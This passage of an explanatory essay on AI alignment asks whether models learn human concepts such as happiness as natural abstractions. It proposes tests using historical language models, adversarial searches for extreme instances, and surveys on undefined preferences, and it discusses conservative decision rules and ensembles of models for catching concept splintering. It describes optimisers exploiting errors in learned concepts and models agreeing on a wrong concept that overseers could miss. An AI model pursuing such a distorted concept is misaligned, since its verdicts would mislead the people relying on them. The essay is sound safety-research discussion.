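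The 1930 cut-off is also only the latest date in Talkie's training data, which includes older texts, as Digital Humanities Now's *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) points out. Talkie's concept of honour may therefore combine those of several generations into one that none of them would have recognised.

In the nearest existing experiment, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026, *Time Machine Experiments*) had 240 people talk to either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict whether it would call morally contested situations good, bad or neither. They wanted to know how the conversation changed people's beliefs about the past, and they caution that a historical model doesn't establish what people at the time believed. That limitation matters less for a test of natural abstractions, which would check whether a concept learned from old text leads to later verdicts,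 even if no one alive at the time held them.

Treating later people's views as the correct answers has a deeper problem. Armstrong suspects that people starting again from the same feelings would arrive at a different kind of equality. If several historical models gave the same answers as one another but not as later people, that would be better evidence for a natural abstraction than a single model that happened to match later people.

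### Searching for extreme instances

A system with a goal searches for the cases that score highest, where scores tend to come mostly from errors. Researchers can run the same search on a model that has learned a concept such as happiness, using an image or text generator to find realistic inputs with higher and higher scores. They then mix these inputs with ordinary examples and ask people who don't know the scores whether each one is a case of happiness.

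If the model has learned a natural abstraction that people share, they should keep accepting the inputs as the search raises the score. If it has learned a bundle of features, the search should exaggerate some and abandon others, and at some point people should reject the inputs or start to disagree about them. For example, the search might produce an enormous smile on a face that otherwise shows terror.

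The researchers should also test a rejected input on models that weren't used in the search. The search may have exploited a peculiarity of one model, in which case the concept may not be at fault.

| Other models | People | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reject it | Reject it | The first model made its own mistake |
| Accept it | Reject it | The models share a concept that differs from the human one |
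| Accept it | Accept it | Models and people share a concept that is stable this far |
| Disagree | Disagree | The concept has splintered |

The second row would be the worst result for alignment, because the models' agreement would look reassuring until someone compared it with people's judgments. It would also count against the claim that natural abstractions are human concepts, though not against the claim that learners converge. The result in the third row is only as reliable as the search, since a stronger optimiser might find something that people reject.

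### When there is no right answer

All these tests eventually reach cases on which people disagree. Researchers then have no reference answer for marking a model's verdict right or wrong.

Armstrong distinguished two situations in his 2020 account. In the first, people have a preference but haven't expressed it in enough detail, and more feedback from them will solve the problem. In the second, the preference itself is undefined, and asking more questions isn't enough. A system that gets an answer anyway may have created the preference by asking.

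Researchers could try to tell the two hypotheses apart by asking people about a strange case, explaining the relevant facts, asking again, and then asking once more a month later. They should use several accurate explanations, since Armstrong observes that a story can exploit people's feelings about an ambiguous case.

| Situation | "Yes" at first | "Yes" after the explanation | Same answer a month later |
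|---|---|---|---|
| Preference not yet expressed | 60 | 93 | 95 |
| Preference undefined | 55 | 52 | 58 |
| Settled preferences that differ | 55 | 54 | 96 |

The last row falls outside Armstrong's distinction. Each person has a clear view, but the views conflict, so the problem is political rather than conceptual. A single survey couldn't distinguish this case from an undefined preference, because 55% say yes at first in both.

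Even without a right answer, researchers can compare these results with the models' answers. A model that has learned the human concept should be confident where people have settled on an answer and uncertain where their preferences are undefined. If 20 models confidently agree about a case that people change their minds about from month to month, the models have probably learned something more definite than the human concept. Wentworth could call it the natural abstraction that people had been approximating, but people might still not want a machine to pursue it.

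### What each result would mean for design

If the tests show that a concept such as happiness is shared and stable, designers could use the approach in the 2023 edition of *The Plan*. They would look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target and then "Retarget the Search", which means making the system's own planning process pursue that concept. They would not have to define happiness in words or collect examples of every possible case.

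It would still require a planning process that designers can find and redirect. A commenter on the 2025 edition also doubted that the AI would contain the right target. The commenter expects concepts such as love and humour to be less natural for AIs than for people, and thinks people's values will develop in ways that depend on how human minds work. Designers would then have to point the AI at something more indirect, such as what people would want after much more thought. The commenter doesn't expect an AI to learn that concept without teaching, and can't see how anyone would direct a search towards it even if the AI had learned it.

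If the concept splinters, the system has to notice. Armstrong argues that detecting splintering would fill a gap in existing proposals for cautious AI. Quantilisers, for example, choose at random from the best few per cent of actions instead of always taking the best one, but the method doesn't specify how cautious to be. He proposes that a system become more conservative when its reward has several natural refactorings, and very conservative when they differ greatly. It would also ask for human feedback only at those times, because feedback is slow and expensive.

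One conservative rule is to choose the action with the best worst-case score. Suppose an AI can either run a million cheerful one-minute programs or improve hospitals, and it doesn't know whether the programs count as happy. Suppose also that the programs are worth 100 if they count and −20 if they don't, because they use up resources, while the hospitals are worth 10 either way. An AI that averages the two possibilities would run the programs, because they average 40. An AI following the conservative rule would choose the hospitals, because their worst case is 10 and the programs' worst case is −20.

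Asking people makes sense if they have a preference they haven't yet expressed. If their preference is undefined, the system should avoid the choice for as long as it can, or let people decide openly and with time to reconsider. Armstrong adds that a system often needs to resolve only the ambiguities it will meet. If workers remove most of the odd objects before they reach a sorting robot, the robot needs a way to handle the few that get through, but not a complete theory of rubes.

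No detector will catch every case. A commenter told Armstrong that measures of uncertainty can prevent many failures but won't guarantee success, and Armstrong replied that detection is a matter of degree. Designers could catch more cases by keeping several independently trained models in the system and checking how they disagree. If the disagreement were scattered, the system could take a vote; if the models split into camps, it should stop and ask. But if every model had learned the same wrong concept, they would not disagree, so people would still have to inspect some of the cases on which all the models agreed.
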